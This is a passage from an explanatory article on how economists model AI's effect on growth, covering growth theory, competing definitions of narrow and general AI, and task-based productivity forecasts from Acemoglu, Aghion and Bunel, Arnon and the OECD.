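# Narrow AI, General AI and Economic Growth: How Forecasters Treat the Transition

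## What makes an economy grow, and where does AI enter the account?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking. Economists' forecasts of its effect on economic growth, the yearly rise in the value of what a country produces, differ widely. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimated the effect from AI's cost savings on individual tasks. As Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) restate his result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, or under 1% over a decade. By contrast, Potlogea and Ho (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe forecasters who think AI could plausibly make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year.

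Forecasts differ in large part because forecasters assume different kinds of AI. Narrow AI can do only some of the economy's tasks, so people are still needed for the rest and the gain tends to be small. General AI can do essentially all the tasks people do, so the gain can be enormous. But this explains only part of the disagreement, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how fast AI will improve. Most of these forecasters still start from the same body of growth theory, which goes back to the 1950s.

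### Growth rates and levels

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Income per person has grown steadily, by roughly 2% a year, for about 150 years, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

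Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total that includes the earlier years' gains. At 2% a year, output doubles in 35 years. At 15% it doubles in five, and at 30% in under three. Over a decade, an economy becomes 22% larger at 2% annual growth, four times as large at 15%, and nearly fourteen times as large at 30%.

A forecast can be about the level of output or its growth rate, and people often confuse the two. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year. An invention that makes it 10% more productive, and that firms take ten years to adopt, has a level effect. It causes a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to 2%. An invention that permanently raises growth to 3% a year has a growth effect.

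| Year | No invention | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |
| 100 | 724 | 797 | 1,922 |

After ten years, nobody could use the output figures to tell the two inventions apart, because the one with only a level effect also produces growth of almost 3% while firms are adopting it. Once adoption ends, the extra growth stops, and the economy remains permanently 10% richer than it would have been without the invention.

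*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of a level effect. Better lighting raised output per hour as workplaces installed it, and the extra growth ended once nearly every workplace had it. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because factory owners rearranged their buildings around it, other inventions followed, and engineers kept improving the dynamo itself, producing a series of overlapping level effects. The compound microscope raised growth by making research cheaper, which sped up later discoveries. Baily and colleagues think generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. They add that businesses have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies, which holds down the yearly gain even when the eventual gain is large.

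### Capital, labour and reinvestment

In the simplest account, an economy makes its output from two inputs, labour and capital. Labour is the work people do. Capital is the stock of things people have made to produce other things, such as machines, buildings, software, and the chips and data centres that run AI.

Capital accumulates with output but labour does not, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) write in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory. In the model that Solow (1956) set out, people consume part of each year's output and save the rest, which becomes new capital. The new capital raises output, which raises savings and so adds still more capital. A rich country can train its workers better, but it can't turn part of its output into more adults.

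The capital loop hasn't already produced runaway growth because capital has diminishing returns. If a workshop of ten people gets a second set of machines, output rises but doesn't double, because the same ten people now have to divide their time among more equipment. In a common textbook version of the model, in which a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the machines with the same workforce raises output by 26%, and doubling output takes eight times the machines. The country then saves twice as much as before, but its capital stock is eight times as big, so the stock grows at a quarter of its old rate, and more slowly still once some of the savings must go to replacing worn-out machines.

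Robert Solow concluded in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), that if a country permanently saves more, it will grow faster for a while and end up with higher output than it otherwise would, but its lasting growth rate will be the same. Economists call this a level effect.

AI first enters the account here, because an AI system that does a worker's job is capital, and a firm can buy more of it. According to Potlogea and Ho, the main lesson of the research on very fast growth is that people can accumulate AI labour far more easily than human labour, and that the larger workforce drives the acceleration across a range of standard models.

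### Productivity, the labour share and ideas

If more capital can't explain lasting growth, something else must. Economists estimate how much growth it accounts for by subtracting the contribution of the inputs from the growth of output. They usually weight the inputs using the labour share, the portion of national income paid for work, which is about 60% in the United States. They reason that competing firms will bid wages up to roughly what an extra hour of work adds to output, so labour's share of income measures how strongly output responds to labour.

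With a labour share of 60%, 1% more labour adds 0.6% to output and 1% more capital adds 0.4%. If labour grows by 1% in a year and capital by 3%, together they add 0.6% plus 1.2%, or 1.8%. If output grew by 3%, the remaining 1.2 percentage points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. TFP is a broader measure than labour productivity (output per hour), which also rises when workers get more machines.

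US output per hour doubled between 1909 and 1949, and Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the increase to technical change "in the broadest sense" and the remaining eighth to additional capital. He had expected capital to matter more. Edward Denison later divided the broad category further, in work that Solow cites, and found that education explained 30% of the growth in output per worker from 1929 to 1982 and the advance of knowledge explained 64%. Solow asked readers to treat these results as a guide to orders of magnitude. That seems right, because total factor productivity (TFP) is calculated as a remainder and so includes measurement errors as well as technology.

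The labour share has been fairly steady over long periods. Trammell and Korinek identify this and the steady growth rate as the two regularities on which economists built modern growth theory. Both might no longer hold if machines can replace workers generally.

TFP growth comes from new ideas, including chip designs, vaccines and better ways to run a warehouse. For most of history, living standards barely changed from one generation to the next, and the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) attributes the growth of the past 200 years to a constant flow of innovation. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2005) starts from the unusual fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A better tractor design can help every farm that buys the new model, while one more tractor helps only one farm. A country can therefore double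 its output by doubling its workers and factories while using the same designs. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

Jones (2023) argues in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that, in the long run, how fast living standards rise depends on how fast the number of people searching for ideas worldwide grows. The supply of human labour therefore limits growth in the production of both goods and ideas. AI could loosen both limits, and Jones has written that growth could speed up if machines replace people in producing ideas.

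### Tasks, and how well one can stand in for another

A single total for labour is too coarse for forecasting AI's effect on growth, because AI takes over particular pieces of work. Economists therefore describe production as a combination of many tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Tilling the soil, one of Jones and Tonetti's examples, has remained the same task as farmers have moved from doing it by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a GPS-guided tractor.

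In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The firm gains nothing at the moment it switches, because the two costs are equal. It gains afterwards because machines improve at the task faster than workers do, by an estimated three percentage points a year or more.

The effect of cheap machines on total output depends on how well a plentiful task can make up for a scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage increase in how much people buy of one thing relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, because nobody wants extra left shoes, however cheap they are. Two things are complements if their elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

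Trammell and Korinek (2020), an earlier and longer version of their review, gives everyday examples of complements and substitutes. Food and other goods are complements. When food was scarce, people spent a large share of their income on it, and that share shrank as food became plentiful. Factory-made and handmade goods are substitutes, so when factories made their products cheap, people spent a larger share of their money on them. Similarly, if the tasks AI makes cheap are complements to other tasks, they should take up a shrinking share of the economy even as people use far more of them.

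The usual formula for combining tasks keeps the elasticity constant:

Y = [α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + … + αₙYₙ^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, n is the number of tasks, and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task done. The weights α₁ to αₙ reflect how much each task matters and add up to one. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Some economists instead report ρ (rho), an equivalent measure that is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. The formula can't be used as written when σ = 1, so economists replace it with its limiting case, the Cobb-Douglas function, which the workshop arithmetic above is also based on.

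Two tasks with equal weights are enough to see how it behaves. A machine does task 1, and engineers keep improving the machine. A person does task 2, and the amount stays at 1. Total output is then:

| Amount of task 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

In the first column, output doesn't quite double when the machine becomes a hundred times better, and it never will, however much more the machine improves. The person's task has become a weak link, meaning it is still slow or scarce and so limits total output however cheap the other tasks get. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares this to a car in which some parts could withstand 300 miles an hour and others could not. The same post considers software, on which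 Americans spend about 2% of GDP. If AI made software free and unlimited, the formula with an elasticity of 0.5 would give a one-time gain in total output of about 2%.

Which column best describes the real economy is partly an empirical question. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole, and Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that the figure today is no higher than one. But those estimates come from economies in which people still did many tasks that no machine could do, so they don't show what would happen once machines could do them. Jones and Tonetti treat a worker and a machine as perfect substitutes within any single task. If machines could do every task, capital could produce output without any labour, even if the tasks were as complementary as left and right shoes.

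## Where do forecasters draw the line between narrow and general AI?

An economist can let machines do every task in a growth model by changing one assumption. Judging whether a real AI system meets that assumption is harder, because people have used "strong", "narrow" and "general" in several senses. Some were asking what software can do, some how it affects an economy, and one whether a computer could have a mind.

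### Where the terms came from

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went back to the full passage and found that Simon still expected people to keep many kinds of work. People often remember the quotation as a failed prediction that machines would replace all human labour.

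Simon's reason was comparative advantage. A firm does best by using machines where their advantage over people is largest, and people where it is smallest. In Simon's example, quoted in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand workers, even though computers are faster at both jobs.

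Simon got the date badly wrong, since the computers of 1980 could do only a small part of human work. But he separated what machines can do from what firms will use them for, and definitions of general AI still differ over which of the two they are based on. He also thought machines would match the brain at solving problems within about ten years, but eyes, hands and legs would take much longer to replace. In 2026 AI is still more advanced at thinking than at physical work.

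"Strong AI" began as a term in philosophy. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. His "weak AI" was the more cautious view that computers are a useful tool for studying minds, so the term isn't a synonym for narrow AI. To argue against strong AI, Searle imagined sitting in a room and following English rules for matching Chinese symbols. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese. He concluded that a computer following such rules wouldn't either.

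Economists have little use for Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI. A company that used his Chinese room to answer letters from Chinese customers would get the same replies whether or not anyone inside understood the letters. Machines could therefore replace every worker without being strong AI.

An early use of "artificial general intelligence", in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), gave the term a practical meaning. It referred to systems that rival the human brain, can reason with general knowledge, and could do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as running a mine or planning a battle. Gubrud added that such systems needn't be conscious.

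Specialised AI was making money well before "narrow AI" became a common name for it. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to one kind of problem. Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that one of them, R1, which helped configure computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation $40 million a year by 1986. Goertzel (2007), an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, used "narrow AI" for programs that are very good in one domain, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. He believed he had picked the term up from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

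Kurzweil contrasted narrow AI with "strong AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Goertzel preferred "AGI", partly because Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning, according to Proulx (2007), a summary of one of Goertzel's articles. Goertzel was mainly interested in learning, and thought an AGI should be able to work out a game's rules from examples, or arrive in a new country and pick up the language and customs. He admitted that this definition was fuzzy, and it includes nothing an economist could use in a model.

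### What growth forecasters count

Trammell and Korinek define AGI as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. This sets a high standard for cognitive work but leaves out physical work and cost. Their models depend on a different concept, transformative AI, which makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. In the usual formula, this means the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above one. Nobody could establish that by testing an AI system in a laboratory, because the elasticity describes a whole economy and depends on the prices of robots and electricity as well as software quality.

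Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines AGI by what is feasible with enough computing power, or "compute". For each kind of valuable work, the amount done is

X = L + Q/c

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute assigned to it, and c is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If c is 5 for drafting contracts, 50 units of compute will do as much drafting as 10 units of human work. If no amount of compute would be enough, c is infinite. An economy has AGI once c is finite for every kind of valuable work, including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines.

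Restrepo extends this to work that seems to need a human touch. He asks whether an anxious patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI system performed as well as the best in the world, knew the patient thoroughly and never got tired. In his view, enough compute could make up for whatever the machine lacks, so c may be very high but is still finite. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's work, doubt that this holds for sport, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Sport does look like an exception, since people still watch sprinters race even though cars have been faster for over a century. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that people may also stay in demand for childcare, religious services and the oversight of AI.

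Such exceptions may not matter much for growth. Thompson and colleagues propose a weaker definition, under which AGI exists once computers can do enough tasks that expanding those tasks alone would raise total output without limit, even if people still do the rest. In the earlier two-task example, the improving machine would count as AGI if the elasticity of substitution were 2, but not if it were 0.5, because the person's task would then limit output. Whether software counts as AGI can therefore depend on the economy in which it is used.

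OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition includes every kind of valuable work, but systems need to outperform humans at only most of it.

| Definition | Which tasks | How well | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Trammell and Korinek | All cognitive tasks | At least as well as skilled people | Left out | Not mentioned |
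| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Counts if it is valuable | Not mentioned |
| AGI, Restrepo | All valuable work | Well enough to replace human work | Included | Finite, but may be too high to be practical |
| AGI, Thompson and colleagues | Enough for output to grow without limit | Well enough to replace human work in those tasks | Only if growth needs it | Finite, but may be too high to be practical |
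| Transformative AI, Trammell and Korinek | No list of tasks | Well enough for capital to drive growth on its own | Only if growth needs it | Low enough for firms to use it widely |

A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. An AI that could do anything a skilled person can do at a desk, in a world where no robot could repair a boiler or bathe a patient, would be AGI by Trammell and Korinek's definition but not by Restrepo's. Whether it met OpenAI's definition would depend on how much of the economy's valuable work people do at desks. If it cost $1,000 an hour to run, firms would still hire people for nearly everything, and it would not be transformative.

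Trammell and Korinek show that capital could multiply quickly even if machines were far from doing all work. If robots could mine ore, build factories and make more robots, capital could reproduce itself while people still taught children and cut hair. How much consumers gained would depend on how well capital could replace people in producing what consumers buy. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because rapid growth in consumption with a steady labour share requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly one in consumer goods.

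### How many tasks, how well and at what cost

The "general" in AGI comes from psychology, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field on a Temple University website. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can summarise much of the pattern in a single number, called *g*. Software's abilities don't have to go together like this. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. Calling an AI system "general" therefore leaves several separate questions open.

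One dividing line is how many tasks the system can do, and the difference between most tasks and all tasks matters a lot for growth. Suppose AI could do 60% of tasks, weighted by importance, in unlimited amounts, and people kept doing the same amount of the other 40%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, total output would rise to at most 2.5 times its old level and then stop. This enormous gain would still be a level effect, meaning that it wouldn't permanently raise the growth rate. Such a system could be narrow AI in a growth model even if it were AGI under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

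The line can also depend on how well a system performs tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems against skilled adults on non-physical tasks. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Thompson and colleagues contrast such technical definitions, which focus on cognitive abilities, with Restrepo's economic definition.

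An average score is also a poor measure of reliability. Suppose a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes. It will finish a ten-step task correctly 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. An employer could give it the short task and check the results, but would still need a person to supervise the long one, and that person's time could limit output.

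Restrepo's AGI differs most sharply from transformative AI in cost. He stresses that AGI makes it possible to do all work with compute, but that this may not be practical. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the computers in the economy could together perform about 10²¹. If AGI needed as much computing as a brain, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. The estimate of total capacity dates from 2023, and capacity has grown quickly since, but even a hundred times as much would replace at most ten million people, a small part of the world's workforce.

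Trammell and Korinek work out when firms would start buying machines that can do all work. In one of their models, firms can buy ordinary equipment, which makes workers more productive, or robots, which do the workers' jobs. If capital earns a third of income, firms start buying robots once the equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot that does one person's work. With $200,000 of equipment per worker, firms would not buy a robot at $1 million, but they would once the price fell below $400,000. They would also buy at $1 million if equipment per worker rose above $500,000. Machines that can do all work could therefore exist for years before they changed the economy, and might eventually change it even if they never got cheaper.

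Some evidence suggests that such delays are long. Svanberg and colleagues (2024), cited by Thompson and colleagues, found that for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. This result may not apply to today's language models, because a firm can use one model for many tasks and spread its development cost over all of them.

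Researchers have also tried to measure generality directly. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI models with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, such as knowledge, reasoning and memory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but GPT-5 got zero for storing long-term memories. That zero might matter more to an economist than the total, because an assistant that can't remember last week's instructions is a poor substitute for an employee. The measure also covers only cognitive abilities, so a model could score 100% and still be unable to do physical work.

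### Where the models of late 2026 stand

It would be odd to call the best models of late 2026 narrow in Goertzel's sense. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel gave chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving as examples of specialised areas in which separate narrow AI programs worked. A single leading language model can now work in most of these areas, and can also write software, analyse documents and operate a computer.

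The models are still weaker at physical work and at some long projects that they must keep on course without help. They fall short of Trammell and Korinek's AGI because skilled people still outperform them at some cognitive tasks. They are further from Restrepo's AGI because nobody yet knows how to make a machine do much ordinary physical work, such as rewiring an old house, at any price. OpenAI's definition is the hardest to apply because the result depends on which work is counted. The models might be close to meeting it if only work done on computers counts, but they probably are not if all paid work does. They are also not yet transformative, since most production still needs people.

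A model can answer questions about every occupation and still be narrow in the economic sense. When a firm builds a house, AI can draw the plans, check them against the regulations and order the materials, but people still have to lay the bricks and connect the pipes. If the desk work accounts for 20% of the cost and AI makes it free, the house becomes 20% cheaper, but improving the AI's drawings after that won't reduce the cost further.

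An economy might not need any single general system. Thousands of specialised machines would satisfy Restrepo's definition if together they could do all valuable work. Firms can also change the work to suit the machine. Langlois gives the example of railway companies, which laid tracks because a steam locomotive can't cross rough country as a walker can. He argued in 2002 that it would continue to make economic sense to build specialised machines and leave people the work that requires judgement in unclear situations. Language models have weakened the case for specialised machines, because one model can do so many different things. But the railway example is still relevant to forecasters who count how many of people's current tasks AI can do, because firms may be able to automate a job without a machine that can do it the way a person does.

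Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if it spreads to many industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Electricity is a standard example. It changed almost every industry, yet factories still needed workers. Narrow AI can also be a general-purpose technology, so the term does not imply general AI. Economists who expect AI to add a fraction of a percentage point to growth can use the term, and so can those who expect growth of 30% a year.

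## How is growth forecast when AI is assumed to stay narrow?

Forecasters who assume that AI will stay narrow usually estimate how many tasks it will change and how much it will save on each, then add up the savings. The economists Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and describe it as the prevailing method. The forecasts they survey range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. Much of that spread comes from differences in the estimates forecasters use.

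### Hulten's theorem

The sum relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose an economy spends $100 producing its output, and $5 of that goes on bookkeeping. New software then makes bookkeeping 10% cheaper, so the same output costs $99.50. The workers and machines no longer needed for bookkeeping can make 50 cents' worth of other things, and total output rises by about 0.5%. In general:

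productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

Here that is 5% × 10% = 0.5%.

Forecasters like the theorem because they can use it without knowing how tasks fit together. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, note that it holds for any efficient economy in which doubling all the inputs doubles output. For a small change, it doesn't matter whether tasks are complements or substitutes.

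When the cost of a task changes a lot, its share of spending changes too, so using the original share can cause a large error. Suppose firms spend $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping and need a fixed amount of it, however cheap it gets. Halving its cost saves $2.50, halving it again saves only $1.25, and ten halvings save a little under $5 in total. A forecaster who kept using the original 5% share would count a gain of 2.5% each time, or 25% in total. If cheap bookkeeping instead replaced other kinds of work, firms might spend a growing share of their money on it, and using the original share would understate the gain.

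### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's forecast uses four inputs, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares with those of later papers. One input is the share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI, which he put at about 20%, weighting tasks by their share of GDP. That figure came from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in a US database of occupations by how much of each one a language model could do.

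Firms won't use AI for every task it could do, because it sometimes costs more than a person. Acemoglu assumed that they would find it worthwhile for 23% of the exposed tasks. He took that number from Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how often US firms would save money by using computer vision to automate visual tasks at current prices. Multiplying the exposed 20% of the economy by 23% gives 4.6%.

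He estimated the saving on those tasks by averaging the results of two experiments. Customer service agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive, and people doing professional writing gained 40%, an average of 27%. AI saves labour but not office space or equipment, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the overall saving is 27% × 53.5%, or 14.4%.

The forecast is then 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's first draft gave 0.71% because it used a labour share of 57%, and some accounts of his work still quote 0.71%.

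Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and whose answers are easy to judge. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on the circumstances, and an AI system may have no objective measure of success to learn from. His lower figure is about 0.55% over the decade, which he was still giving in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He expects GDP to rise by more, 1% to 1.5%, since firms that become more productive also tend to invest more.

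The estimate is low mainly because the share of tasks is small. Even if AI did all the labour in that 4.6% of the economy for free, the formula would give a gain of only 2.5%. The saving on each task also matters. If AI took over half of all tasks but did them only 1% more cheaply than people, productivity would rise by just 0.5%. Acemoglu made a similar point in June 2026, saying that widespread automation can bring little gain if the machines are only slightly better or cheaper than the workers.

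### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and got a result ten times as large. They took 60% of tasks as exposed to AI, assumed that AI would be profitable in 50% of those, and put the labour saving at 40%. With a labour share of 57%, this gives 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The result is larger because they roughly tripled Acemoglu's first input, doubled the second and raised the third by half, and the formula multiplies these inputs together.

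Aghion and Bunel make a strong case against the 23%. That figure describes computer vision at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get any cheaper. In Svanberg and colleagues' own projections, the share rises to about 50% within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and to about 80% if they halve every year. The 60% is weaker because it comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that a share of tasks roughly equals a share of GDP. Using the lowest value they found for every input gave a result of 0.07 percentage points a year, and using the highest gave 1.24.

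Two forecasters can get different exposure figures from the same ratings. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) estimates that 40% of the economy is exposed, twice Acemoglu's share. Both used ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five groups. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could do at least 90% of it, while Arnon counted any task of which AI could do at least 50%. According to Arnon, the figures differ because Acemoglu misread a score of 0.5 as meaning that AI could do half of a task, when it was only a label for the middle group.

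Arnon kept the 23% as a starting point but assumed the inputs would grow. In his forecast, the affected part of the economy rises from just under 10% to about 15% over two decades, and the labour saving rises from 25% to 40%. If labour makes up about 60% of the cost of those tasks, the gain is 15% × 40% × 60%, or 3.6%, which is close to his result of 3.7% by 2075. He forecasts a gain of only 1.5% by 2035.

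Working sector by sector, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) forecast in *Miracle or Myth?* that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. They assumed a 30% gain on each task where firms use AI. Their 2025 slides, also titled *Miracle or Myth?*, give adoption rates of 23% in the low case and 40% in the high case. The economists didn't reduce the 30% by the labour share, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the office. That choice alone makes their saving per task about twice Acemoglu's.

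The OECD team then added two effects that the simple sum leaves out. When AI makes legal work cheaper, banks and builders that buy legal services save money too, which raises the total. The second effect lowers the total, because sectors that become much more productive often shrink as a share of the economy, as bookkeeping did in the example above. US productivity in making computers and electronics rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. The OECD's forecast is therefore lower when the gains are concentrated in a few sectors whose customers don't want much more of what they sell.

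| Forecast | Tasks exposed | Exposed tasks where firms use AI | Saving on those tasks | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.66% over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | 6.8% over ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | Varies by sector | 23% or 40% | 30% of all costs | 0.25–0.6 points a year |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
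| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% of labour cost | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% of labour cost | About 3% by 2030 |

These results are less independent than they look. Acemoglu, Arnon and the OECD team all used Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and many of the papers use the same customer service experiment. If those ratings or that experiment are misleading, most of the forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

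Forecasts also vary by country. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. One reason is that the sectors most exposed to AI, such as finance, software and professional services, make up about a quarter of the US economy but about 15% of Italy's or Japan's. The OECD team also expects Italian and Japanese firms to adopt AI more slowly.

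Official forecasters have stayed near the low end. In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office projected that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*. The OECD team raised its estimate slightly, to 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, in a later version of its 2024 paper, according to the abstract in himaginary (2025), *奇跡か伝説か?*, a Japanese economics blog.

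### Why these are level effects

A firm that uses AI to cut the cost of drafting contracts by 14% saves that money every year, but its costs fall only once. Narrow AI therefore raises growth only while firms are still adopting it.

Arnon forecasts that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at its peak in the early 2030s. The boost then falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s, because firms will already have used AI in many of the places where it is profitable. Growth stays just under 0.04 points higher permanently, because the sectors that gain most from AI were already growing faster than the rest and will make up more of the economy. The full gain over fifty years is 3.7%, less than two years of ordinary 2% growth.

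Aghion and Bunel call the gain from automating goods and services transitory, though better AI could restart the process by making more tasks worth automating or by saving more on each.

### Why the gains might come late

Multiplying shares by savings shows how large a gain will be, but not when it will come. Economists who regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, often estimate both from history.

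Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity noticeably. Replacing the steam engine did little by itself, because early electric factories kept the layout from water and steam power, in which one long rotating shaft drove all the machines and similar machines had to stand side by side along it. In the 1910s, small electric motors let each machine run on its own, so factory owners could put machines in the order the work required. The large gains came from this rearrangement, which led to the assembly line.

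Aghion and Bunel used this history for a second forecast. European labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, so if AI has a similar effect to electricity, it should add 1.3 percentage points a year. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% a year when computers and the internet spread after 1995, which suggests a gain of 0.8 points. Both figures are higher than the 0.68 points they got from the task formula.

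The comparison with history has its own weaknesses. It attributes all of the faster growth in Europe in the 1920s to electricity, although the continent was also recovering from a war. It is hard to say when the thirty years began for AI. Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which would put the gains in the mid-2020s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put them in the 2050s.

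Reorganising also distorts the statistics. A firm might have 100 workers who produce 100 units a month. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 90. Two years later, the same 100 workers produce 115. The ten workers were investing in a better way of running the firm, but statisticians mostly can't measure this kind of investment, so they record a 10% fall in productivity. Later they record the benefits without counting the redesign as an input, so they overstate productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs, like the letter J.

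Haskel has tried to include some of this hidden investment. His central estimate, in MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*, has AI adding as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe. This is well above Acemoglu's figure but far from explosive growth.

The J-curve makes forecasts hard to check early. Weak productivity figures in the first few years could mean firms are still reorganising, or that AI isn't very useful to them. An economist who expects large gains can therefore explain away bad figures for a long time. The J-curve explanation is more convincing when there is separate evidence that firms are investing in reorganisation, such as by retraining staff or rebuilding their computer systems.

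### Old data and missing science

One objection to these forecasts is that their inputs are out of date. The exposure ratings are based on language models from 2023, with or without additional software, and several of the experiments used models of about the same age. Models have improved a great deal since then, so newer ones can presumably do more of the tasks in the database and save more time on each.

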